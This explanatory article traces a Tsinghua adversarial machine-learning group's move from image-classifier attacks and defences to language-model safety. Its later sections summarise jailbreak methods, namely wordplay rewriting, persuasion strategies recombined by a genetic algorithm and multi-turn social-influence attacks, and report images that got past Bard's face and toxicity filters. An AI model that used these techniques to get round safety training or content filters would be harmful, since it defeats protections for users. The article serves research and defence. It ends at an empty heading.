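# From Image Robustness to Language-Model Safety: The Work of Tsinghua's Adversarial Machine Learning Researchers

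## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the Tsinghua group's work on images

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone chooses the input to make them fail. For years the field worked mostly on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "bus". More recently, much of it has moved to the language models behind chat assistants. From 2017, Professor Jun Zhu of Tsinghua University in Beijing, his colleague Hang Su and students including Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang published attacks on image classifiers and defences against such attacks. From 2023, members and former members of the group turned to language models, using much of the vocabulary and method of their image work.

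### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' :\ \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} J(x', y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it. This attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a specific wrong label and changes the image to reduce the loss computed with that label.

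Without the condition under the "arg max", the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could fool the classifier by swapping the photograph for another. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, limits how far an attacker may change an input. The group's work mostly measures distance by the largest change to any single value in the image (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of these values by up to 8, independently of the rest. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Changing it to 140 would exceed the budget even if the attacker changed nothing else.

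Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by about 47, although each value changes by at most about 3% of its range. If the shifts were random noise of the same size, their effects on the score would mostly cancel out.

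For a neural network, Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction. The method works, but the explanation behind it is in dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that clean images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was more non-linear along the attack's direction than along a random one.

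Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on their own model and uses it on the target model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of examples that still work on the target ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data.

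### The group's main tools

The attack that made the group's name is a fix for poor transfer. Attackers had already found that many small gradient steps beat one large step on the model they held, but that the resulting images transferred worse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2018, added a running memory of earlier gradients:

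$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The division puts all gradients on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and at the authors' preferred value of 1 the attack adds up every gradient so far. The step size $\alpha$ is the budget divided by the number of steps, so with a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step changes a pixel value by at most 1.6.

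Two models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, but each also makes some odd errors that the other doesn't. An attack that follows only the latest gradient can easily end up at one of these errors. The accumulated gradient is in effect an average, so it cancels directions that flip from step to step and keeps the ones that recur, which are more likely to lead to errors both models share. Dong and his co-authors measured steadier directions with momentum. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that steadier steps make the total change larger in Euclidean length and that this alone may help the attack.

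Momentum had a large effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When each pixel value could change by at most 16 out of 255, images built to fool the Inception v3 network also fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time with plain repeated steps and 48.8% with momentum. Both methods fooled Inception v3 itself every time. In the group's later benchmark, momentum showed no such advantage on the much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

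Attacking several models at once raises transfer further. The attacker takes a weighted sum of the models' logits (the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities), $l(x) = \sum_k w_k l_k(x)$, and runs the momentum attack on the sum as if it came from a single model. An image that fools all of them probably exploits something they have in common. Dong and colleagues attacked three networks together and tested the images on a fourth, Inception v3, and 87.9% fooled it. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of summing their logits gave 83.3%. They compare the procedure to ordinary training, with the attacked models as the training data and transfer as generalisation.

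Kurakin and colleagues report that the Tsinghua team came first in all three tracks (untargeted attack, targeted attack and defence) of the 2017 NeurIPS competition, which Google Brain organised. Within months, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) described a stronger attack that combined momentum with random resizing and padding of the image. It succeeded on average 73.0% of the time against leading competition defences and official baselines, compared with 66.4% for the Tsinghua team's winning attack.

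On the defence side the central tool came from elsewhere. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is again the attacker's problem of finding the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $S$, that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights $\theta$ that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, the trainer runs a multi-step gradient attack on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the attacked versions. If the loss were low for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. But the gradient attack only approximates the inner maximum,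 so this training gives good evidence that a network is robust but doesn't prove it. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack.

The group's benchmark, published at a conference in 2020, tested 15 attacks against 16 defences, eight of them on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Its main novelty was plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps. Comparing defences at a single budget can mislead. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, beat the Mądry version at a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lost to it at 0.15. Some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 are below, for a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

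| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 3.2% |
| The group's own ensemble defence | 94.1% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry version) | 87.3% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 84.9% | 56.8% |

Adversarial training held up best, though it lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat, and the group's own entry did poorly. Pang's *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a slide deck from about 2021, also lists adversarial training first among the defences the field had converged on. He also warns about rankings. Published comparisons of TRADES and the Mądry version had contradicted one another because they used slightly different values for weight decay, a routine training setting.

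### What happened when others attacked the defences

The group's competition-winning defence was a denoiser, a network trained to remove the perturbation from an image before the classifier received it. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks in the competition, but only 11.8% against the worst one. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran a standard gradient attack through both. Accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The Tsinghua group had stated that their white-box tests assumed an attacker unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such an attacker is of no practical use, which seems right, since any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence.

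An attack designed against the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, built one for each of thirteen published defences and got past all of them. Three were by Pang and Tsinghua colleagues:

- A new training loss left the model with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack. When the attackers aimed directly at the quantity the model used to choose its label, accuracy dropped below 0.5%.
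- An ensemble whose members had learned to disagree in their wrong answers went from a reported 48.4% to 0%. Tripling the attack's step size was enough to bring it down to 26%.
- A defence that blended each input with random other images went from roughly 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without it.

None of this required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the problem to how the defences had been tested. Nearly all thirteen papers included some adaptive attack, but their researchers had stopped too early or reused an attack built for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues also left open whether versions of these defence ideas could still help.

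### How a chat model learns to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Safety alignment is further training that makes the model decline harmful requests while staying useful. In a common method, people write or select example conversations, with good answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Then human raters, or another model in their place, compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second round of training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers may also add known attacks to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. This training changes how the model responds, but much of the knowledge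 from the first stage stays in its weights.

Safety and helpfulness conflict. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A milder form of this fault, called over-refusal, is refusing harmless requests.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use role-play or other persuasion, some bury the request in a very long input, and some append a string of apparent gibberish found by an algorithm. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for a user.

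### From pixels to words

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. It is an opinion paper, and Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, also co-wrote both attacks on the Tsinghua defences, but the differences it describes are concrete.

Gradient attacks are harder to apply to text than to images because text is discrete, while pixel values are nearly continuous. An attacker can change a red value from 120 to 121 and expect the loss to move a little in the direction the gradient gives. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "car", and changing one word can shift the output unpredictably. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that one well-known gradient attack on text takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, about a quarter of a million queries,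 to find a 20-token suffix. They call current gradient methods for text unreliable and recommend searching over the text directly. The momentum attack on images needed only ten gradient steps. Skilled people still routinely outperform automated attacks on text, which was never the case for images.

Scoring also changes, because a script can count a classifier's wrong labels, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers now usually leave that decision to another language model. These models make mistakes, and Rando and colleagues note that many count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. People without expertise also often cannot tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

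The hardest difference to resolve is that text has no agreed equivalent of the image budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change the input, although some later work proves bounds for language models under restricted conditions. A change of 8/255 in pixel values leaves a cat looking like a cat, so the correct label stays the same and any change in the model's output is an error. Image attacks need this limit because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog would also change the correct label. With jailbreaks, a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was, so there is no natural limit, and researchers generally let the attacker write anything. That makes jailbreak results hard to compare. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, fall in between because the attacker can change continuous pixel values within a budget, but somebody must still judge the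 text output.

### Habits from the image years

When Zhu's group turned to language models, it kept working habits that it shared with the rest of the image field. Seven of them appear in its later papers.

- Stating a threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, how far the attacker may change the input and what the attacker knows about the model.
- Optimising the attack. The researcher searches for the worst input with an algorithm instead of replaying a list of known bad ones.
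- Checking transfer, by trying an attack on models that played no part in building it.
- Adaptive testing. This one lapsed badly across the field: Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent language-model defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the majority had originally reported rates near zero.
- Adversarial training, with fresh attacks made against the current version of the model.
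- Looking for guarantees. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label. Pang considered such defences promising but less effective in practice than adversarial training.
- Publishing benchmarks that others can run. The best-known for images is the leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up, where more than 120 models have faced the same fixed suite of white-box and black-box attacks.

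## Where the researchers went and what they published

Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang, two of the students behind the group's image work, finished their doctorates under Jun Zhu in 2022. Dong stayed at Tsinghua, while Pang moved to Singapore to join Sea AI Lab, the research arm of the company that owns the shopping platform Shopee. Most of the language-model papers that followed came from either Tsinghua or Sea AI Lab, and the two sets differ enough to treat separately.

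### The researchers in Beijing

Dong worked at Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher from January 2022 to February 2025, then became an assistant professor at the university's College of AI. His staff profile, Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*, groups his main work into attacks, defences and benchmarks. In each group, early image research sits next to later work on large models:

- Among the attacks, the momentum method sits beside attacks on commercial models that accept images, such as GPT-4o and Gemini.
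- The defences begin with an image classifier built from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise. They end with STAIR, which trains a language model to reason about risk before it answers.
- The benchmarks run from the 2020 comparison of image defences to MultiTrust, a set of trustworthiness tests for vision-language models.

Dong describes scientific understanding of the most advanced models as a foundation for building safe and reliable AI. The profile also mentions that his alignment method was used on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. This appears to refer to RealSafe-R1, a version retrained by Dong and his co-authors, not by DeepSeek.

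Several others made the same change in research subject while staying close to the group. Hang Su, who co-wrote the momentum paper, was still publishing with Dong in 2026. Xiao Yang, who finished his doctorate under Zhu in June 2023, had specialised in fooling face recognition. At the GeekPwn hacking contest in 2021, his project on adversarial glasses completed every challenge against commercial face-recognition services. By 2025 he was first author of a benchmark for agents, models that carry out tasks through a computer's graphical interface.

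Yichi Zhang, a doctoral student of Zhu's, wrote a workshop paper in 2021 on fooling programs that locate objects in images. He was later first author of MultiTrust, STAIR and RealSafe-R1. Huanran Chen published a paper with Dong, Su and Zhu in 2024 on using diffusion models as provably robust image classifiers. In 2025 the same four released a preprint with Zeming Wei on the worst-case robustness of language models.

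Xingxing Wei took his doctorate at Tianjin University and worked at Alibaba before joining the group as a postdoctoral researcher with Zhu from 2017 to 2019. He then moved to Beihang University, also in Beijing, where he became a full professor in 2024. His student Yao Huang is a co-author of both STAIR and RealSafe-R1, so the "Beijing group" spans at least two universities. It also has a collaborator outside Beijing, Zhijie Deng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Deng and Dong shared first authorship of a 2020 paper on adversarial training, and Deng co-wrote RealSafe-R1 in 2025.

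The group also has ties to RealAI, a Beijing AI company. Zihao Xiao, who finished a master's degree in the group in 2018, joined the company, according to Tsinghua University's *Alumni*. After graduating, he co-wrote the 2020 image benchmark and led a 2021 paper on attacking face recognition. Pang gave a talk at RealAI in 2020. People moved and collaborated between the group and the company, but that doesn't show that RealAI chose the research topics.

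### The researchers in Singapore

Pang already knew Chao Du, one of his colleagues at Sea AI Lab, from their work on detecting adversarial examples. In August 2018 the two of them and Dong won a GeekPwn contest in adversarial attack and defence in Las Vegas. Du finished his doctorate under Zhu and Bo Zhang in 2019, spent about three years at Alibaba, and joined Sea AI Lab in 2022. He describes his focus as probabilistic methods for generative modelling, meaning models that produce new images or text, and does not mention safety in that description.

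Pang has since left Sea AI Lab, and Du appears to have left too. Sun (2026), in *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*, reports that Pang announced on social media in January 2026 that he was moving to Hunyuan, the Chinese company Tencent's family of AI models. KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan* gives his starting date as 4 February. His job was to lead reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models that handle several kinds of data, starting with generative models. On 2 November 2026, DoNews' *消息称腾讯混元强化学习负责人庞天宇离职* relayed an unnamed insider's report that Pang had left Tencent and would most likely start a company. The article included no confirmation from Pang or Tencent.

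Du next joined AMI Labs, the startup of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, according to French Tech Journal's *Chao Du*. This entry in the journal's directory of AMI Labs staff places him in the Singapore office. The directory also lists Min Lin, who co-wrote most of Pang and Du's papers at Sea AI Lab (*Min Lin*). AMI Labs trains models mainly on visual data to predict how situations will develop. Sea, their former employer, helped fund the startup, according to EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*.

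### Counting the papers

Publication lists show roughly when each branch turned to language models. The table below counts conference and journal papers, but not preprints or workshop papers. A paper counts as a language-model paper if its main subject is a language model, a vision-language model, or a system built on one. Papers on text-to-image and text-to-video generators are excluded, as are papers on models that only match pictures with captions. Including the caption-matching papers would add one to Dong's total in 2024 and one in 2025.

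The figures for Dong come from *Yinpeng Dong*, his record in the computer-science bibliography dblp, and those for Pang come from *Pang, Tianyu*, his list on ML Anthology. The table omits three papers on Pang's list that appear to belong to another researcher with the same name.

| Year | Dong: all papers | Dong: on language models | Pang: all papers | Pang: on language models | Pang: on attacks or safety for language models |
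|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 19 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 25 | 19 | 8 |

Dong's zero for 2023 leaves out an early workshop paper on image attacks against Google's chatbot Bard. His 2025 figure leaves out five papers that the NeurIPS and ICCV conferences accepted that year, three of them on language or vision-language models. Adding all five gives 10 of 18, or 56%, close to the 54% in the table.

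Dong's subject changed faster than his published papers suggest. All six of his 2025 papers outside the language-model count appeared in journals, which often publish long after the research is done, and at least three of them were preprints in 2023. His preprints are more current, because researchers post them as soon as a paper is ready. In 2025, 20 of his 22 preprints were about language or vision-language models, compared with 6 of 20 in 2024. The other two from 2025 were about text-to-image generators, and none of the 22 was about recognising images.

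The record for 2026 is still thin. By April, dblp listed one preprint, on how reasoning develops inside language models. The ACL Anthology page *Yinpeng Dong*, which lists his papers at language-processing conferences, adds two more. One presents a jailbreak, and the other presents a test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The Anthology covers only language research, so these two papers don't show whether his image work has stopped.

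Pang's numbers are also incomplete because ML Anthology leaves out language-processing conferences. In 2024 he published two more papers at such conferences, both on general training methods for language models. Including them would make that year's figure 5 of 9.

Paper counts also reflect a network of collaborators more than one person's interests. Dong is not the first author of any of the 13 papers from 2025. One of them, a survey of large-model safety with dozens of authors, counts the same in the table as STAIR. Pang is usually the second author or later. The direction of the change is still clear, especially in the preprints.

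### Attacks in one branch, a wider mix in the other

The Singapore branch began with attacks. All four of Pang's language-model safety papers from 2023 and 2024 describe ways to make a model fail:

- adversarial images against vision-language models;
- extracting training data, which means getting a language model to reproduce text it was trained on;
- Agent Smith, in which one image spreads a jailbreak among agents;
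- an improved jailbreak built from a few example dialogues.

The 2025 papers extended this line of work to the ways people rank models. One showed that a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, could score highly on automatic benchmarks. Another studied rigging votes to raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The branch was now also publishing work on protecting models, including a method for continuing safety training as new jailbreaks appear and a study of unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model.

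The researchers in Beijing published attacks and benchmarks in 2024, then alignment methods in 2025. The text attacks mostly keep the approach of the earlier image attacks, in which an algorithm searches for an input that works. The momentum method used gradients to adjust pixel values, while the text attacks try different phrasings and persuasion strategies, often using another language model to do part of the search.

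*AutoBreach* (2025), by Jiawei Chen, Xiao Yang, Dong and others, disguises a request with wordplay. A language model generates rules for rewriting requests and improves them before the attacker contacts the target, which saves queries. The researchers report an average success rate above 80% with fewer than ten queries, on targets that included GPT-4 and Claude 3. Gradient attacks on text need far more queries, although they search very differently. Prompts built for GPT-4 also transferred to OpenAI's o1-preview.

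*Breaking the Ceiling* (2025), by Yao Huang, Dong, Wei and others, describes a second attack. It argues that earlier automated jailbreaks were limited by their fixed set of strategies. The researchers used a psychological theory of persuasion to split strategies into components, then recombined them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes the most successful candidates. According to the ACL Anthology abstract, the method succeeded more than 90% of the time on Claude 3.5, where earlier methods had failed completely.

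By 2026 the search had moved from single prompts to whole conversations. *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, which Dong co-wrote, plans an attack over four turns and chooses among 18 kinds of social influence at each turn. It needed 2.46 queries on average and had a near-perfect success rate on several major models. When the researchers removed parts of the method, the largest effect came from removing the cues that made a request concrete and ready to act on. Some appeals to legitimacy backfired. The percentages in these three papers aren't directly comparable because the target models differ, but the low query counts suggest that black-box attackers can succeed with few resources.

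The two branches continued to collaborate. Xiao Yang, from the Tsinghua side, co-wrote Sea AI Lab's 2023 paper on vision-language models with Pang and Du, and Pang and Dong co-wrote the 2025 safety survey with many others.

### How far "migration" fits

The researchers only partly left image work, which continued for years after the first language-model papers. In 2024, 15 of Dong's 19 published papers were about subjects other than language or vision-language models, including three-dimensional objects, face recognition, and attacks on image classifiers. In Singapore, Pang and Du co-wrote a 2023 paper on using images from diffusion models to improve adversarial training. Wei still has funding for the older subject, including a grant for recognising objects under adversarial conditions that runs to the end of 2027 and another for robust deep learning that runs to the end of 2029.

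Many of the researchers who turned to language models didn't stay with safety either. Of Pang's 19 language-model papers in 2025, 11 were on general topics such as reasoning, training data and handling long texts. None of the six papers from 2026 on his list is about attacks or safety. The Tencent team he joined also works on general topics, and its Hugging Face page, *Tencent-Hunyuan-Multimodal-RL*, includes a recent paper on the mechanics of reinforcement learning for language models. Sea AI Lab's site prominently features Sailor2, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages, with Pang and Du among its authors.

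The Beijing researchers stayed closer to safety but also worked on other topics. In December 2025, Dong and three co-authors released a case study on drawing out leading models' mathematical ability, using a problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

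## Adversarial images against vision-language models

By 2023 several chat assistants accepted images as well as text, so attackers could again work by changing pixel values. Two papers from that year tested how well earlier image attacks worked on these vision-language models. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore and its university partners attacked open models, while researchers at Tsinghua and RealAI attacked commercial chatbots.

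### How an altered picture reaches the language model

Most vision-language models contain a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The language model receives this embedding with the user's question and writes an answer. It has no other information about the picture, so if the embedding of a panda is close to that of a cat, the answer will probably be about a cat.

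An attacker cannot access the encoder inside a commercial chatbot, but many similar encoders are public. The best known is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. Encoders trained on similar data tend to learn similar features, so a transfer attack built on several public encoders, called surrogates, has a fair chance of misleading a private one.

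### Steering open models towards a chosen sentence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) studies targeted attacks, in which the attacker alters an image to make the model describe something chosen in advance. Each pixel value may change by at most 8 out of 255, and the attacker may not change the user's question. The researchers attacked six open models but treated them as black boxes, so the attacker could send images and read the answers but not look inside the model. Yunqing Zhao did the work as an intern at Sea AI Lab.

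They compared two objectives. The direct one pulls the picture's embedding towards the embedding of the target sentence. The other takes a detour: a text-to-image generator first draws the target sentence, and the attack then pulls the picture's embedding towards that of the drawing:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} f(x')^\top f(x_{\text{target}})$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate encoder, $x$ the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, and $x_{\text{target}}$ the drawing. The product grows as the two embeddings become more similar.

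On the surrogates, the direct objective looked much better. With one version of CLIP, it raised the similarity between picture and sentence from 0.094 to 0.576, while the indirect objective reached only 0.239. But the drawing generated from the sentence scored just 0.261, less than half as much as the direct objective's picture, so optimizing the direct objective had probably exploited a quirk of that encoder. The indirect objective did better on all six target models. The momentum attack had addressed the same problem of overfitting to a surrogate in image classifiers.

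The researchers then added queries, in which the attacker sends the target model many slightly different copies of the picture, compares each answer with the target sentence, and uses the differences to estimate how to change the pixels. Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu had already combined transfer with queries to attack image classifiers in 2019.

For these attacks, the paper reports how similar the model's answer was to the target sentence, as measured by CLIP's text encoders, and gives no success rates. The table shows the average over five encoders.

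| Target model | Unaltered picture | Pulled towards the sentence | Pulled towards the drawing | Drawing plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

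Unrelated captions have a similarity score of about 0.4, so only the increase above that matters. Transfer alone worked well on BLIP and UniDiffuser, though BLIP's result may be inflated because the paper also uses BLIP as a surrogate. It had almost no effect on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. Adding queries moved the answers clearly towards the target on all six models, but the average similarity doesn't show how many individual images succeeded.

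In one example, BLIP-2 described a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car after an attack that targeted a sketch of a Porsche. MiniGPT-4 remained wrong throughout a conversation, answering follow-up questions as if the image showed the scene the attacker had chosen.

### Attacking Bard and other commercial chatbots

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tried transfer on products whose design they did not know. They attacked Google's Bard in September 2023, with no queries to guide the attack. Their main method is untargeted. It pushes the embedding of the altered picture away from that of the original, in three public encoders at once:

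$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i \|f_i(x')-f_i(x)\|_2^2$$

The second method attacks whole open vision-language models instead of their encoders, and raises the probability that they produce a particular wrong sentence. The researchers used 100 pictures and a budget of 16/255, twice that of the Singapore paper. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, not just the colour, background or number of objects.

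Attacks that pushed an image's embedding away from the original fooled Bard on 22% of the pictures, while attacks that tried to make the model produce a chosen sentence fooled it on 10%. Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, and that Bard's language model was probably much larger than the open ones. If so, an attack on the encoder alone would transfer to Bard more easily because it doesn't depend on the language models being similar.

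The same 100 altered pictures also caused errors in other chatbots. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, named the wrong main object 45% of the time, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot did so 86% of the time. Microsoft's Bing Chat was wrong 26% of the time and rejected another 30% of the pictures because it detected noise in them. On the unaltered pictures, none of the four chatbots was wrong more than 4% of the time.

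With only 100 pictures, sampling error alone puts Bard's true rate anywhere between about 15% and 31%, so its four-point lead over Bing Chat means little. Bard does better when rejections also count as failures. It answered without misnaming the main object 73% of the time, compared with 44% for Bing Chat.

The evidence for using several surrogates comes from even fewer pictures. In a test on 20 pictures, attacks built on a single encoder succeeded 0% to 5% of the time, attacks built on two succeeded 10% to 15% of the time, and the attack built on all three succeeded on four pictures, or 20%. The trend fits what the group had found with image classifiers, and a larger study later confirmed it.

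### Wrong descriptions and broken safety rules

The attacks in both papers mainly make a model misdescribe a harmless picture. This is close to the error in earlier attacks on image classifiers, because the changes to the image are again too small to alter the correct answer.

A jailbreak aims instead to break a model's safety rules. Whether the model recognises the picture hardly matters. Misleading the image encoder may not be enough, because the language model can still refuse the request.

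In the Bard experiments, Dong and colleagues also attacked two of Bard's filters, a face filter that rejected pictures with human faces and a toxicity filter that rejected violent, bloody or pornographic ones. They got 36% of 100 toxic pictures past the toxicity filter. Against the face filter, the success rate ranged from 4% on high-resolution portraits at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 38% on small pictures at 32/255. Such filters are classifiers, so this was an old kind of attack, but it made a safety measure fail. The researchers left black-box attacks on the safety alignment of commercial models to future work.

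*Seeing No Evil* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, measured how often images optimised on one open model, with a budget of 32/255, made other models answer harmful requests. Across four sets of requests, the attack succeeded on average 17.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Attacks that only change how a model describes an image have succeeded much more often against the same generation of models, with half the budget. The number of surrogate models may explain part of that gap, since the most successful of those attacks used twelve.

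Robustness to one safety attack is also a poor predictor of robustness to another. *PHANTOM* (2026) compared multimodal jailbreaks on fifteen models. One method had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but worked against almost every other model. Those two were particularly vulnerable to a different method, which worked less well on the open models.

### What the 2023 attacks kept from image research

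The attack on Bard kept the momentum paper's pixel budget of 16/255 and the earlier practice of attacking several surrogates together. Its 100 pictures came from the dataset of the 2017 competition.

The attacks used momentum less consistently. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary repeated gradient steps for their transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues used the common weakness attack, a newer method that Dong and Zhu had developed with Huanran Chen and Yichi Zhang. It searches for a change to the picture that is close to a good solution for every surrogate and lies in a region where the loss is fairly flat, which makes the change likely to fool a somewhat different model too. They combined it with a technique by other researchers that varies the picture's frequency content during the attack.

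The main difference from attacking image classifiers is that these models output text. A picture of a dog on a beach has many correct descriptions, and an attack that makes one of them less likely may lead the model to write another, so the sentence-based attack on Bard had to aim at a specific wrong answer. Pushing embeddings apart avoids this problem during the attack, but the problem remains when scoring the results. The Singapore researchers used a similarity score and the Beijing researchers used a strict rule about the main object, so their results cannot be compared directly.

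### More surrogates, higher success

A year later, Liu, Chen and colleagues, again including Dong and Zhu, returned to the effect of using more surrogates in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024). If surrogates act like training data, as the momentum paper suggested, adding more should help an attack the way more data helps a model.

Using up to 64 image classifiers as surrogates, they found that the success rate of targeted attacks followed a simple rule:

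$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

$T$ is the number of surrogates, while $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target model and the object the attacker wants it to identify. Each doubling of $T$ adds about the same number of percentage points, which cannot continue indefinitely because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The paper also proves that the attack approaches the best possible one as $T$ grows if the surrogates are independent random draws from all models. The paper notes that the surrogates it used were not, so the evidence for the rule comes from the experiments.

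The original momentum attack worked poorly with this many models because their gradients pointed in such different directions that the average shrank towards zero and the image stopped changing. The common weakness attack did not have this problem.

To attack commercial vision-language models, Liu and colleagues switched to twelve public CLIP encoders and altered each picture to move its encoding towards one of five kinds of object. With perturbations limited to 8/255, GPT-4o mentioned the target object in 22% to 58% of cases, depending on the object. At 16/255, the range was 52% to 99%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ranges were 18% to 56% and 42% to 91%. Cars were the hardest target at both limits on every model compared.

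The higher figures need some care because the judge, another language model, only checked whether the description mentioned the target object. As the number of surrogates grew, the added patterns also began to look like the target. Liu and colleagues write that at 16/255 and above the task starts to turn into image generation. A model that mentions a cat is partly right if a faint cat is visible in the picture. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had looked for signs of the target in their perturbations and found none. Under a stricter count at 8/255, which also excluded pictures that looked heavily corrupted, Liu and colleagues' attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time for most target objects.

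### Commercial models in 2026

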